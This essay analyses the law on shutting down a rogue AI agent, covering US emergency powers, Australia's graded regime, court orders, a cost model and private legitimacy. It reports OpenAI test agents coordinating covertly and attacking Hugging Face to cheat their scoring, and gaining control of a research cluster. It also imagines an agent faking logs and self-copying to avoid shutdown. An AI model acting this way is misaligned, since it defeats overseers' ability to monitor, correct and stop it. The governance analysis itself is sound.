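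Companies that obey orders under either section get little protection from lawsuits. Section 202(c) excuses violations of environmental law, such as excess pollution from a power plant. Section 215A extends that protection to its own orders and also excuses violations of the Federal Power Act, but it does not require courts to dismiss claims of gross negligence. Neither section expressly blocks a claim by a data centre's customer for lost business. A utility could argue that a federal order overrides such a claim, but a court would have to agree.

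Companies can recover some of their costs, though it may take a long time. TransAlta received an order in 2025 to keep a coal plant in Washington state available. In October 2026 federal regulators again rejected its proposal to recover the cost, though the company may try again, according to Troutman Energy Report. The owner of the Michigan plant put its net costs at $43 million, Canary Media reported.

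### The October 2026 order

In October 2026 the secretary issued a section 202(c) order that directly affected data centres. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., faced high demand while many power plants were closed for maintenance. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) announced the order, which was in force from 13 to 16 October and let PJM direct backup generators to run as a last resort. According to the press release, the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation. Combs (2026) noted in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that the order applied to customers with very large electricity demand.

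The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), an earlier order in the same series issued in July, covers generators and batteries at data centres and other large sites. It exempts those serving hospitals, emergency call centres, water treatment and similar facilities. PJM can pass its instructions through local electricity companies and must tell the department within a day which generators it has called on.

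These orders free up grid electricity for other customers while the data centre keeps computing on its own supply, which is nearly the opposite of a shutdown. Still, they show that the government is willing to give orders about equipment on a customer's premises, and they set up a chain of command for doing so. Nobody knows how well that chain works. PJM nearly used it on the evening of 2 July, and the Congressional Research Service could not establish how much backup generation has run under such orders.

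### Section 706 and the "internet kill switch"

Cutting a data centre's network links would isolate an agent without turning off the electricity. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the President a limited power of this kind. The President can close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a disaster or another national emergency. Congress added a power over wires in January 1942, but it applies only if the President proclaims a war or threat of war involving the United States. In an AI disaster without a foreign enemy, the President therefore couldn't use it to close the fibre-optic cable an agent was using.

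If there were a threat of war, the government could close "any facility or station for wire communication". The Act defines wire communication broadly enough to cover an internet exchange and probably a data centre's network connections, though perhaps not its servers. A closure can last until six months after the threat ends, unless Congress stops it sooner. The section requires the government to pay owners just compensation when it uses or controls their equipment, but does not clearly require compensation for a closure. It protects carriers from liability for giving official messages priority, but contains no similar protection for closing down.

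In 2010 Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper proposed a more modern power in the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, which would have let the President declare a national cyber emergency. Federal officials could then have ordered the owners of designated critical infrastructure to take emergency measures for 30 days at a time, using the least disruptive means feasible. The sponsors argued that this was more limited than section 706. Critics called it an "internet kill switch". A Senate committee approved the bill, but the full Senate never voted on it.

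In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off most of the country's internet during mass protests. When the senators introduced a new version of their bill the following month, it expressly denied any official the authority to shut down the internet. An AI shutdown law could raise the same fear of censorship. It would be easier to defend if each shutdown order had to name a particular system, account or facility and could not be based on what people were saying.

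Mobile networks already have a shutdown procedure, Standard Operating Procedure 303. The federal government developed it after the London bombings of July 2005 prompted officials to have mobile service cut off in New York's road tunnels. As the court described it in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* (2015), a state or federal homeland security official requests a shutdown, and a federal coordination centre checks that the request is genuine, questions the official about whether the shutdown is necessary, and notifies the carriers. Restoring service follows a similar process. The procedure specifies whom to call but doesn't establish whether a carrier has to comply. Data centres could benefit from a similar procedure, particularly because a capable agent might fake a shutdown request to disable a competitor or a hospital.

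### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President promote national defence by making companies put defence contracts first and by allocating materials, services and facilities. The Act's definition of national defence now includes protecting critical infrastructure. Governments have mostly used the Act to get more of something, such as weapons or medical supplies, but the Commerce Department's rules also allow directives that forbid a company to use selected materials, services or facilities.

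The government could therefore try ordering a data centre to stop running an agent on certain machines. The operator might object that leaving machines idle doesn't allocate them to anything. The government would have a better argument if it reserved the machines for federal investigators, who need the evidence on them. No court has ruled on using the Act this way. Most of the Act's powers are temporary. The renewal Congress passed in 2018 ran to 30 September 2025, so officials would need to check that a later extension was in force.

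The Act's protection for companies that obey is permanent and much stronger than the Federal Power Act's. Under section 707, nobody is liable for damages or penalties resulting "directly or indirectly" from compliance with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This could block claims by an injured patient as well as the suspended customer.

In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court held that the protection could apply even though the government had relied on informal requests. McDonnell Douglas had delivered airliners late, partly because the government wanted military production for the Vietnam War to come first. A jury awarded Eastern about $25 million, but the appeals court reversed the verdict. A data centre that acted on an official's phone call might have a similar defence, but only if the request was an exercise of powers under the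 Act.

Section 707 gives companies a defence against liability but does not require the government to cover their losses. For that reason, in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide the US military used in Vietnam, for settling veterans' lawsuits. The section could be copied almost word for word into Lieu's bill, which has no such protection.

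### Australia's graded powers

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 is the most useful model because it lets the government increase its involvement in stages. Parliament added the emergency powers in 2021 and has since extended some of them beyond cyberattacks.

Australia's home affairs minister can use these emergency powers when an incident has affected a critical infrastructure asset, or is likely to. There must be a material risk of serious prejudice to the country's social or economic stability, defence or national security. The minister must also be satisfied that no existing regulatory system offers a practical and effective response.

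The least intrusive measure is to direct a company to provide information. If that is not enough, the government can direct the company to take an action or refrain from one, but only if the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself and the direction is proportionate and technically feasible. As a last resort in a cyber incident, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, can intervene in the company's systems if the prime minister and the defence minister both agree first. It may change or remove software and disconnect machines.

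Suppose the agent in Colgan and colleagues' scenario were running in a Sydney colocation centre and breaking into major hospitals. The minister could probably direct the colocation centre to disconnect the customer's servers, because the Act covers data storage and processing and allows directions to firms other than the victim. If the centre refused, the directorate might be able to disconnect them itself. The powers would be harder to use against an agent that was quietly renting machines and copying itself, because officials would have to show a likely effect on critical infrastructure.

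The staged approach also addresses the worry that officials know too little. They can demand information before giving orders, and normally have to consult the company before directing or intervening, unless the delay would defeat the purpose. But each stage has its own conditions, which take time to meet, and a minister who suspects a fast-moving agent may not want to spend hours proving that a company is unwilling to act.

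| | Federal Power Act, 202(c) | Federal Power Act, 215A | Communications Act, 706 (wires) | Defense Production Act | Australia's 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | War or an electricity emergency | Attack on the grid, or a geomagnetic storm, that the President identifies in writing | Proclaimed war or threat of war | Need to promote national defence | Serious incident affecting critical infrastructure |
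| Who orders whom | Energy secretary; grid operators, utilities and generators | Energy secretary; grid bodies and owners, users or operators of critical electric infrastructure | President; owners of wire communication facilities | President or delegated agencies; businesses | Home affairs department, with the minister's authorisation; firms in covered sectors |
| Duration | No general limit; 90 days, renewable, if environmental rules conflict | 15 days, renewable | Until six months after the threat ends, or sooner if Congress decides | No general limit on an order | 20 days, with new authorisations possible |
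| Maximum penalty | Civil penalty of $1 million a day, before inflation adjustment | Same | A year in prison for individuals; $5,000 for companies; more for aiding a foreign country | $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both | Two years in prison, a fine or both for defying an action direction |
| Immunity for obeying | Environmental law only | Environmental law and the Federal Power Act, with an exception for gross negligence | None for closing a facility | Damages and penalties, even if the order was invalid | Damages claims over good-faith compliance |
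| Compensation | Terms the parties agree or regulators set | Recovery of certain substantial, prudent costs | For government use or control; unclear for closure | Payment under priority contracts; no general right when an order bans a use | No general right; just terms if the government acquires property |

The penalties in the older laws were not designed for today's technology companies. A $5,000 fine would not influence a cloud provider, though the threat of prison might influence its executives. The time limits are more useful, because a 15-day or 20-day limit forces officials to reconsider an order while the evidence is fresh. The Defense Production Act would be safer with such a limit.

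### What critical-infrastructure status adds before an emergency

An emergency order is more likely to work if officials already know which facilities exist and whom to call. Many countries collect this information by designating certain services as critical infrastructure and imposing duties on the companies that provide them.

The Australian Act requires companies responsible for designated assets to tell the government who owns and operates them. The companies must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it significantly disrupts an essential service, or within 72 hours if its effects are less severe. Many also need a written risk management programme. The government can impose further duties on operators of the most important systems, including response plans and cyber exercises. A drill for an AI emergency could show that night staff at a data centre have no authority to disconnect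 a customer.

The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states had to put into national law by October 2024, applies similar duties to most medium-sized and large cloud and data-centre providers. They must manage security risks, plan for crises and register with the authorities. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Regulators can issue binding instructions, and the maximum fine for the most important companies is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

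US policy also recognises 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, including information technology, but belonging to one brings few binding duties by itself. *Biden puts his stamp on DOE's grid security role* (Behr, 2024) describes a presidential memorandum that made CISA the coordinator of threat assessments across these sectors. A 2022 law will require critical-infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours once the agency's rule is in force. CISA moved its target for the final rule from October 2025 to May 2026.

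Other duties apply only to some cloud companies. Listed companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Providers that serve banks must warn them about serious disruptions, and those that host federal data must meet the government's security standards. The United States has no general federal equivalent of Australia's combination of registration, risk plans and exercises for data centres.

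Most of these duties concern attacks *on* the provider. If a customer's agent attacks hospitals from properly rented machines, the attack may not count as an incident at the cloud company, because the company's own services are working normally. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI came closest to filling this gap in the United States. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers report large training runs and companies report large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

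Customers that rely on AI need risk plans too. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than operators can guard against the risks. A water company that depends on a cloud-hosted model needs a way to keep running if someone shuts the model down. Otherwise, officials might hesitate to stop a dangerous system because services that depend on it would fail.

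### Why US officials could not cut the power quickly

Colgan and colleagues asked whether US authorities could stop an out-of-control AI system by cutting its electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and legally. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away.

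The white paper identifies five ways a power shutdown could fail, including difficulty finding the building where the agent runs, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. These problems make one another worse. Officials who aren't sure of the address will find it harder to persuade a judge, and even if a lawful order reaches the right utility, backup generators may keep the agent running.

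Two events in Virginia show how easily data centres can run without the grid. In July 2024 a fault on a high-voltage line caused the voltage to dip repeatedly, and about 60 data centres switched to their own backup systems. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) puts the loss of data-centre demand in a larger event in 2026 at more than 3 gigawatts. In both cases, equipment designed to protect the servers from unstable power worked as intended. It would also keep a dangerous agent running through a power cut.

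Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects mandatory "ride-through" rules soon, which would require large customers to stay connected to the grid during brief disturbances. These rules would make the grid more stable but leave data centres' backup generators in place. Many data centres store enough diesel for a day or more and can arrange deliveries, so stopping the computing requires cutting off the backup supply as well as grid power. The data-centre operator can do that far more easily than the utility, and many server rooms have an emergency power-off control for fires. A shutdown law should therefore direct its orders to the operator first.

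### The route through the courts

Colgan and colleagues think that if the firms won't act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is a court order, which American judges can issue quickly. A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. Police can also get a search warrant by telephone and seize servers.

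The government has already used the courts to stop harmful software. In April 2011 it obtained a restraining order and seizure warrants against Coreflood, a network of infected computers that criminals used to steal financial information. Officials replaced the criminals' control servers and sent infected machines a command to stop running the program. Coreflood was an easier target than an autonomous agent would be, because it depended on known servers and could not work around their loss.

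Judges can also order third parties to help. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers dialled from two phones. The Court noted that the company was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public and that helping would not be burdensome. Prosecutors could cite the case when asking a judge to make an electricity company help carry out a warrant. But the order in that case did not disrupt phone service, and disconnecting a shared data centre could shut down hundreds of innocent businesses.

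Preparing the case is the slow part, so an order could come days too late even if a judge signed it within an hour of receiving it. Investigators have to trace the agent to a building, identify the right machines and explain why a less drastic measure would fail. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the agent also gives its operator false logs, so the operator may sincerely tell the judge that the investigators are wrong.

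Prosecutors could shorten this process by drafting template applications in advance and agreeing with data centres on how to carry out an order. Congress could create a specific legal ground for stopping an AI system, so the government would not have to rely on laws about human criminals. Neither change would require a new emergency power for ministers or the President.

### Would officials act first and litigate later?

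Colgan and colleagues largely accept that, in a real catastrophe, officials would act to save lives without waiting for lawyers to interpret the Federal Power Act. They write that officials might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles in a civilisational emergency. Their concern is a moderately capable system that runs on identifiable hardware but that nobody can shut down through software.

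The sceptic has some historical support. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court took until 2 June, 55 days later, to rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so. An AI shutdown could be over before a court ruled on it. Police can also enter a building without a warrant when they reasonably believe somebody inside needs urgent help, and they might try to extend that rule to a data centre whose software is endangering people elsewhere.

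Officials have cut off communications without a court order, too. In August 2011, the San Francisco Bay Area's transit agency turned off mobile service in some of its stations for about three hours to disrupt a planned protest. Federal regulators began examining the decision only afterwards. The case supports the prediction that officials will act before their decision is reviewed, but it also shows why people distrust them with this power.

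The transit agency controlled the equipment it turned off. In most AI emergencies, a private employee would have to turn off the equipment. Suppose an official with no clear authority made an urgent call to a utility engineer, asking for a site to be disconnected. The engineer would know that doing so might breach the utility's duty to serve, take other tenants offline and lead to lawsuits. If television news were showing hospitals failing across the country, the engineer would probably disconnect the site anyway. But the engineer would call a lawyer first if the official said only that an agent had probably broken into several hundred companies, and the agent's owner insisted that nothing was wrong.

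Officials who ignored the law would still face practical obstacles. They would have to find the machines, reach someone with access, possibly at night, and stop the backup generators. They could improvise all of this in a long emergency, but they may have only a few hours to stop an agent that can copy itself. Drills and contact lists would help even these officials, and companies are more likely to take part in drills if a statute requires it.

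## Would the firms act in time?

Each proposal for governing shutdown power assumes a different reason why dangerous AI systems keep running. A safe harbor helps if firms want to stop a system but fear lawsuits. A power to order shutdowns helps if firms don't want to stop it, or if nobody has the authority to make them. Neither helps much if a firm can't detect the system or separate it from everything else on its machines. Supporters of discretion expect firms to act without new laws. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that fear of lawsuits matters less than weak incentives and slow detection.

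### What stopped AI systems in past incidents

Perez's finding that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of incidents is based on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses between 2003 and 2026. He used 80 of its 1,480 cases to develop his method and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classify the other 1,400. He excluded 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213.

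Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm, so the four cases out of five without a stop include some in which the firm acted afterwards. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then went back to patrolling. The mall docked its robots within days, but the case counts as one without a stop because the collision was already over.

Infrastructure firms, meaning online platforms and cloud providers, made 34 of the 241 stops, or about one in seven. Companies and other private institutions that withdrew a system made 76, government agencies 58, and courts 41. Automatic cut-offs inside the system accounted for the other 32.

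Perez also found that a stop was possible, at least in principle, in all 972 cases without one. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. The other 632 lacked either the legal or institutional authority to stop it (506 cases) or the technology (126). His example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew for years, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and suspending it.

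The 506 cases appear to be strong evidence for new legal powers, but their category does not separate the authority to stop a system from the authority to make someone else stop it. A company that lacked the right to act would need permission, while a regulator that could not make a company act would need the power to give orders. There is also no separate category for fear of lawsuits. A firm that left a system running because it feared a claim would probably be among the 340, along with firms that did not notice the problem or did not care.

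The pattern reverses for the systems that matter most here. When a stop was possible but absent, technology was the missing element in 51 of 64 cases of physical harm and 30 of 35 cases involving agentic systems. This suggests that a new legal power over AI agents could be useless without the equipment to carry it out. However, Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agentic, so 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. A car's failure to recognise a lorry in bright sunlight is a very different problem from a cloud provider's inability to isolate one customer's agent.

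Agentic systems were also stopped more often than others, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for systems with no autonomy. Perez doesn't know whether this is because people are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous. He treats the result cautiously because the two models often disagreed about how autonomous a system was.

Several other weaknesses affect the study:

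- The database contains publicly reported incidents. If a cloud provider quietly suspended an agent before it hurt anyone, the case would probably never appear, so the 80% figure may understate how often private action works.
- The models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of cases, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Perez resolved the disagreements under rules he had fixed in advance. He also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed, and changed five.
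- He has no measure of how reliably the models separated legal gaps from technical ones. His rules also treated deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, although platforms have no reliable way to screen for them. A different rule would move many of the 506 cases into the technical column.

The study therefore provides better evidence that people seldom interrupt harmful AI than it does about why. Six software cases are too few to settle whether law or technology is the main obstacle to interrupting an AI agent on rented servers.

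### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face. According to METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that investigated at OpenAI's request, about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

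Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to separate serious warnings from routine ones, connected several signals that together revealed the attack. OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with stopping the activity on their own infrastructure. Tom's Hardware, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said the attack ended two days after it was detected.

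Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had closed the flaws used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

Some of the difficulties were mundane. The attack spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day. Its investigators also first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the models' safeguards blocked the attack data because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

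OpenAI took much longer to recognise what was happening, as its technical report shows.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. OpenAI's responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that they don't need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to take a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
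| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts an investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping the active test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
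| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the remaining workloads of the model family involved |

Accounts of the delay differ because they cover different periods. Perez's four days run from Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's discovery. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened. Tom's Hardware's ten days apparently run from 11 July to the public announcement.

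Supporters of discretion can fairly point out that Hugging Face, a private company, contained the attack before any government had identified the attacker. But as the victim, it had the evidence in its own systems and would bear much of the damage, and nobody was going to sue it for evicting an intruder. A cloud provider whose customer is attacking strangers has none of these advantages.

Hugging Face's success was also limited to its own machines, because it could keep the agents out but could not shut them down. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents turned back to OpenAI's internal networks between 13 and 19 July and eventually gained full control of a research cluster. Only OpenAI could have stopped those runs, but it did not yet know that it needed to.

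The law is unlikely to have caused OpenAI's delay. The company controlled the test, had the right to end it and had no customer who could claim damages for a cancelled run, so a safe harbor would have made no difference on 27 June, when its staff let the run continue. Some employees had already seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled the early July incident did not understand how extensively the agents were communicating. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

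OpenAI has an excuse for this, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce alarming activity and warning signs are easier to interpret in hindsight. Stopping the June run also might not have prevented the July attack, since OpenAI paused its tests after the outage and then restarted them. Still, the company's main problem was recognising the danger, and a cloud provider would usually have less information.

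A developer can also lose track of what is running on its own machines. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down every workload using the model family, but six days later it found and shut down another version. If an official ordered a developer to "stop every copy", the developer might honestly confirm that it had done so and be wrong. OpenAI's later shutdowns were precautions taken after it had stopped the attacking runs, so they do not measure how quickly it could act in an emergency.

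In *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, DeepLearning.AI noted that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the attack as an example when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. For most of the episode, there would have been nobody to send a shutdown order to, but a duty to report might have helped. If OpenAI had reported the June and July alerts to an agency, and Hugging Face had reported its intrusion, someone who saw both reports could have connected them before 20 July.

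OpenAI has since overhauled its response system. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automation should remove some of the hesitation that allowed the June run to continue. Automatic shutdown is easier to justify for a company's own experiments, where a false alarm wastes some research time, than for a hospital's account with a cloud provider.

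### When suspension pays

A simple rule helps to separate the effects of protection, incentives and orders. The rule and all its numbers are illustrative, and it assumes that a firm considers only its own money. The firm suspends a customer's system if:

**p × h > (1 − p) × d + r**

Here *p* is the chance that the system is dangerous, and *h* is the harm the firm itself would pay for if a dangerous system stayed online. *d* is the damages it would owe for a wrongful suspension, and *r* is the business it would lose by suspending, whether or not the suspension was justified.

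Suppose *p* is 5%, *h* is $40 million, *d* is $20 million and *r* is $5 million. Leaving the system running costs the firm an expected $2 million (0.05 × 40). Suspending it costs $24 million (0.95 × 20 + 5), so the firm does nothing.

A safe harbor that reduces *d* to zero cuts the cost of suspension sharply, to $5 million, but that is still more than $2 million, so the firm does nothing. If the customer were smaller and *r* were only $1 million, the safe harbor would lead the firm to suspend it. Without the safe harbor, suspending that customer would cost $20 million.

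Now suppose the government orders the firm to act, and the penalty for refusing is $20 million a day, the maximum for emergency violations in Lieu's bill. Assume also that the order does not protect the firm from liability, so customers can still win lawsuits if the system turns out to be harmless.

| Situation | Expected cost of leaving the system on | Expected cost of suspending it | What the firm does |
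|---|---|---|---|
| No new law | $2 million | $24 million | Nothing |
| Safe harbor | $2 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| Safe harbor, smaller customer | $2 million | $1 million | Suspends |
| Order without a shield, first day | $22 million | $24 million | Refuses, if it looks only one day ahead |
| Order without a shield, by the second day | $42 million | $24 million | Obeys |
| Order with a shield, first day | $22 million | $5 million | Obeys |

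A firm would obey on the first day if it expected the penalties to continue, but it might risk disobeying if it expected to overturn the order by the next day. A liability shield would make obeying much cheaper from the start, so the lack of one in Lieu's bill is unfair to the company and could also delay a shutdown.

The order may also change what the firm believes. If the firm assumes that officials have intelligence it lacks, it might raise *p* from 5% to 10%. Refusing on the first day would then cost $24 million and obeying $23 million, so the firm would switch to obeying even without a shield. The effect would disappear if officials had a reputation for issuing careless orders.

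The rule also gives the level of suspicion at which a firm would act on its own. Rearranging it gives:

**p > (d + r) / (h + d)**

With the original numbers, the firm suspends only if it thinks the chance of danger is above about 42%. A safe harbor lowers this threshold to 12.5%. A safe harbor makes less difference if a contract already caps damages, as the standard cloud terms do. If the firm could owe only $1.2 million for a wrongful suspension, its threshold would be about 15% without a safe harbor. Adding one would then change its decision only when it puts the chance of danger between 12.5% and 15%.

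The gap between *h* and the total harm is more important. Suppose the agent would do $1 billion of damage, nearly all of it to strangers. A 5% chance of that is an expected loss of $50 million, so suspension would be worthwhile for society even at a cost of $24 million. But the provider would pay for only $40 million of the damage, an expected loss of $2 million, so it leaves the agent running.

Lawmakers could raise *h* by making firms pay for harm that follows a clear warning. Firms would then have a reason to act before an official arrived, but they might also try to avoid receiving warnings, or cut off customers after any complaint.

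Real firms do not always decide like this. Employees may refuse to keep a dangerous system online, and a company may value its reputation more than this month's revenue. Microsoft gave up some business from an important government customer for reasons that its contracts alone do not explain. But employees can also have reasons to delay a shutdown. A night manager who disconnects a large customer by mistake may lose their job, while one who waits for instructions probably won't.

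A firm also has to pay for an investigation before it can estimate *p*. OpenAI's staff faced no damages for stopping their own test in June, but they let it run because they did not see how serious the situation was. Changing the liability rules makes it easier for a firm to act once it suspects a problem, but doesn't alert it to the problem.

### A rogue agent on leased servers, hour by hour

Colgan and colleagues imagine a rogue agent that a mid-sized firm runs in a colocation centre. The firm sees only false logs, while the centre's operator can disconnect the servers but can't see what they are doing.

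The timetable below is invented and begins at two in the morning, when one victim traces its attacker to an address at the data centre. The operator has the same costs as in the first example: $40 million if it leaves a dangerous agent running, $20 million in damages for a wrongful suspension and $5 million in lost business. The operator updates its estimate as complaints arrive. The last column assumes a law that, unlike Lieu's bill, covers infrastructure firms.

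| Hour | Evidence | Discretion | Safe harbor | Government order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hospital reports an attack. The operator estimates a 5% chance that the agent is dangerous | Night staff record the complaint and call the customer | The same | The same, and the operator notifies an agency |
| 2 | The customer checks its false logs and insists that nothing is wrong | Operator waits | Operator waits | Operator waits |
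| 5 | A utility reports an attack from the same address. The estimate rises to 20% | Operator asks its lawyers | Operator disconnects the servers and preserves them | Agency compares the reports |
| 12 | Three more victims come forward. The estimate reaches 50% | Operator disconnects the servers | Investigators examine the servers | Agency asks for authority to act, while the operator's lawyers advise it to wait |
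| 16 | The agency confirms the address | Investigation begins | Investigation continues | An official gives the order by telephone, and the operator disconnects the servers |

The safe harbor works best on this timetable because the evidence exceeds 12.5% at hour 5 but doesn't exceed 42% until hour 12. The order comes last only because the operator reports the problem and then waits.

 If the operator kept using its contractual rights in the meantime, it would disconnect the servers at hour 12, as it would under discretion.

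A few changes to the scenario reverse the ranking. If the victims are slow to complain and the operator's estimate never rises above 10%, the operator would leave the agent running with or without a safe harbor. An agency that had collected reports from other data centres, or had secret intelligence, might be the only party with enough evidence to act. The operator would also leave the agent running if it had to pay for only $2 million of the harm, because losing the customer would cost it more. Its decision would be the same with five victims or fifty, so only an order would get the servers disconnected.

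If the agent needed eight hours to set up a copy of itself with another provider, a suspension at hour 5 would prevent the copy, but the disconnections at hours 12 and 16 would come too late. Once a second copy exists, stopping the agent depends less on how fast the first operator acts and more on whether the government can order several companies to act together.

All three columns also depend on someone at the data centre being able to disconnect the right servers at night. Suppose instead that the operator has no reliable record of which power and network connections serve this customer, and would have to shut down a whole room. Claims from the other tenants might raise the damages for a wrongful shutdown from $20 million to $100 million. Without a safe harbor, the operator would then wait until it was 75% sure, and it never becomes that sure in the timetable.

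A safe harbor would help with this only if it also blocked the other tenants' claims. An official might hesitate too, knowing that an order would disconnect a hospital with servers in the same room. Accurate records and a tested way to isolate each customer would reduce the harm from a mistake under any of the three policies. They would also spare the night staff from working out which cables to pull while the agent was still running.

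## Whether unelected firms may hold the switch

With a safe harbor, the data-centre operator in the timetable above disconnects its customer once it sees a 20% chance that the agent is dangerous. At that point, by its own estimate, the agent is four times as likely to be harmless as dangerous. Society may want someone to take the risk of cutting off a harmless business, but whether a private company has the right to take it on everyone else's behalf is a separate question.

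Philosophers treat this as a question of legitimacy, the right to hold and use power over other people. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, argues that anyone with power over others has to justify what they use it for, how they use it and why they are the ones who hold it. He writes mainly about companies that run social networks, search engines and AI models, but he applies the test to all power. A provider that stops an agent from attacking hospitals is using its power for a good end, but critics of private shutdown power object to how the provider decides and to the provider being the one who decides.

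### The case against private shutdown power

The patients and employees who depend on a cloud company's customers did not elect its executives and cannot vote them out. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes such private control as "de facto public authority without the ordinary pathways of public authorization". The law professor Frank Pasquale has called the largest technology companies functional sovereigns because they set rules and settle disputes across whole markets, much as a government does.

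In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) criticises the document in which Anthropic sets out principles for its Claude models. He accepts that the company took the work seriously and published the result, but argues that neither confers democratic authority. Critics such as Abiri have in mind companies that write rules for millions of people. Suspending one account for a day is a much smaller use of power, so their objection has less force there. It has more force when a provider decides which kinds of AI system may run at all, or when the account serves a whole city's hospitals.

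People affected by a shutdown may also get no explanation and no chance to appeal. In *Lawless* (2019), the legal scholar Nicolas Suzor argued that internet platforms govern their users under contracts that give the companies almost unlimited discretion, and that platforms should have to meet basic standards of the rule of law. A suspended cloud customer at least receives an email, but a patient whose hospital loses its AI system has no contract with the provider and no right to an explanation.

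A firm could fix much of this itself by publishing its rules, explaining each suspension and appointing independent reviewers. Facebook did something similar when it created its Oversight Board to review content decisions. Lazar considers the board's procedures impeccable but denies that it has the authority to govern, because Facebook set it up unilaterally.

Firms also judge cases in which they have a stake. A provider may be too harsh on an AI developer that competes with it and too lenient on one it has invested in. Publishing reasons would not solve this, since a biased firm can still write a plausible explanation. Someone independent has to make the decision or review it soon afterwards.

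The most demanding objection comes from republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit, who hold that a person is unfree if someone else *could* interfere with them at will. A servant with a kind master is unfree in this sense, and so is a hospital whose cloud provider can cut it off arbitrarily, even if the provider never does.

Lazar rejects this version because he thinks eliminating every chance of domination is neither possible nor desirable. He asks instead how great the risk of wrongful interference is. This approach is more useful for shutdown power, because a data centre will always have a way to turn off the electricity, and the law can only make wrongful use of it less likely. But even on Lazar's view, a provider's good behaviour is not enough if no procedure constrains it, because its customers are relying on that behaviour to continue.

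### Cloudflare's doubts about its own decision

In August 2017 Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, made the case against his own power. Cloudflare speeds up websites and protects them from attacks, and one of its customers was the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site. Cloudflare cut the site off on 16 August, and Prince told employees that the decision was his alone, according to Gizmodo. New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* (2017) quotes his email to staff, which gave the personal reason that he had "had enough" of the people behind the site.

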